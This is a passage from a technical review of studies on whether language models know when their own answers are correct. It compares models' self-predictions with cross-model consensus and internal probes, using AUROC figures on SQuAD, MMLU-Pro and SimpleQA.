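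Two models can rank the same questions as hardest but differ in how readily they output "yes". To allow for this, Moran and Whiting assumed that each model has a hidden continuous score for every question and outputs "yes" when the score passes that model's threshold. They then used tetrachoric correlation to estimate how closely the hidden scores of different models agree. On a general-knowledge test adapted from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, a single factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The pattern was weaker on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which needed three or four factors.

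Models tend to fail on the same questions, so their agreement about which questions they can answer doesn't by itself show a lack of self-knowledge. On the SQuAD test, one factor accounted for about 68% of the variation in performance. Moran and Whiting therefore looked at questions where the models disagreed. If one model says it can answer and another says it can't, the first should do better if their confidence reflects self-knowledge. On a scale from −1 to 1, this relation averaged only 0.037 on SQuAD, and it vanished when Moran and Whiting compared models with similar overall accuracy. One set of mathematics problems seemed to be an exception, but the reasoning models often solved those problems before saying whether they could.

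The average judgement across all the models often predicted a model's errors better than the model's own judgements did. On the SQuAD test, Claude 3 Haiku's own judgements, sampled 20 times per question, predicted its correctness with an AUROC of 0.622, compared with 0.750 for the average across models. For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, the two AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.632 and 0.630.

This weakens the case for self-knowledge, because a model can judge a question's difficulty well without access to its own knowledge. Such a judgment can help detect a wrong answer to a question that looks hard, but not a wrong answer that comes from a common misconception, because the question then looks easy to every model that shares the misconception.

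Predictors trained on correct and incorrect answers show a similar pattern. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. This may be because Qwen can answer more of the questions correctly, but further tests also suggested that a model has little information about its own correctness that other models lack. This doesn't fully agree with Kadavath and colleagues, who had found that models have a modest advantage in predicting their own correctness.

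Moran and Whiting measured models' outputs, however, and a model might have an internal signal that isn't reflected in its yes-or-no answer. Miao and Ungar's accuracy signal was largely of this kind. Moran and Whiting also found a hint of unused information. A simple classifier predicted correctness on MMLU-Pro with an AUROC of 0.706, using surface features of the question and of GPT-4o's reasoning about its confidence, such as how often it wrote "maybe" or "wait".

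Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, the activations did little to improve predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to a single question. Something other than difficulty must explain this, possibly just the line of reasoning the model had started. A model that answers directly with a letter has no such differences in reasoning.

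### Why the correctness signal was weaker in Gemma 3 27B

Kumaran and colleagues' probe for correctness in Gemma 3 27B reached an AUROC of only 0.59, far below the 0.787 that Patel and colleagues got from three features in a much smaller Llama model. The AUROCs for letter probabilities differed by about as much, at 0.62 in Gemma and 0.805 in Llama. Letter probabilities don't depend on training a probe, so the design of the probes can't be the main reason for the gap.

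The questions are a more likely reason. MMLU's subjects differ widely in difficulty, so a signal that varies with the subject already predicts many errors. Kumaran and colleagues used SimpleQA, which consists of questions about obscure facts and varies less in difficulty between subjects. The probe may still have made some difference, since Kumaran and colleagues fitted thousands of weights on about 2,000 questions, while Patel's team fitted three on about 7,000. The models also differ in family and size, but we wouldn't usually expect a larger model to have a weaker signal.

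Yax and colleagues' correlation of 0.73 isn't directly comparable with these figures. They changed the networks, and they predicted the probability of the right letter instead of whether the answer was right. Also, much of that correlation comes from consistency, which is high on confident errors.

In both Gemma and Llama, the internal signal was slightly worse at predicting correctness than the letter probabilities. It could still add information if it is right about different questions. An AUROC among answers with the same high letter confidence would test this, but none of these multiple-choice studies reports one. The test should use new topics, so that the signal can't rely on a learned track record for each topic. It should also include probes on other models' activations, a control that *Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses for trivia and mathematics. If another model's activations predicted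 the confident errors just as well, the signal would reflect the questions rather than what the model knows.
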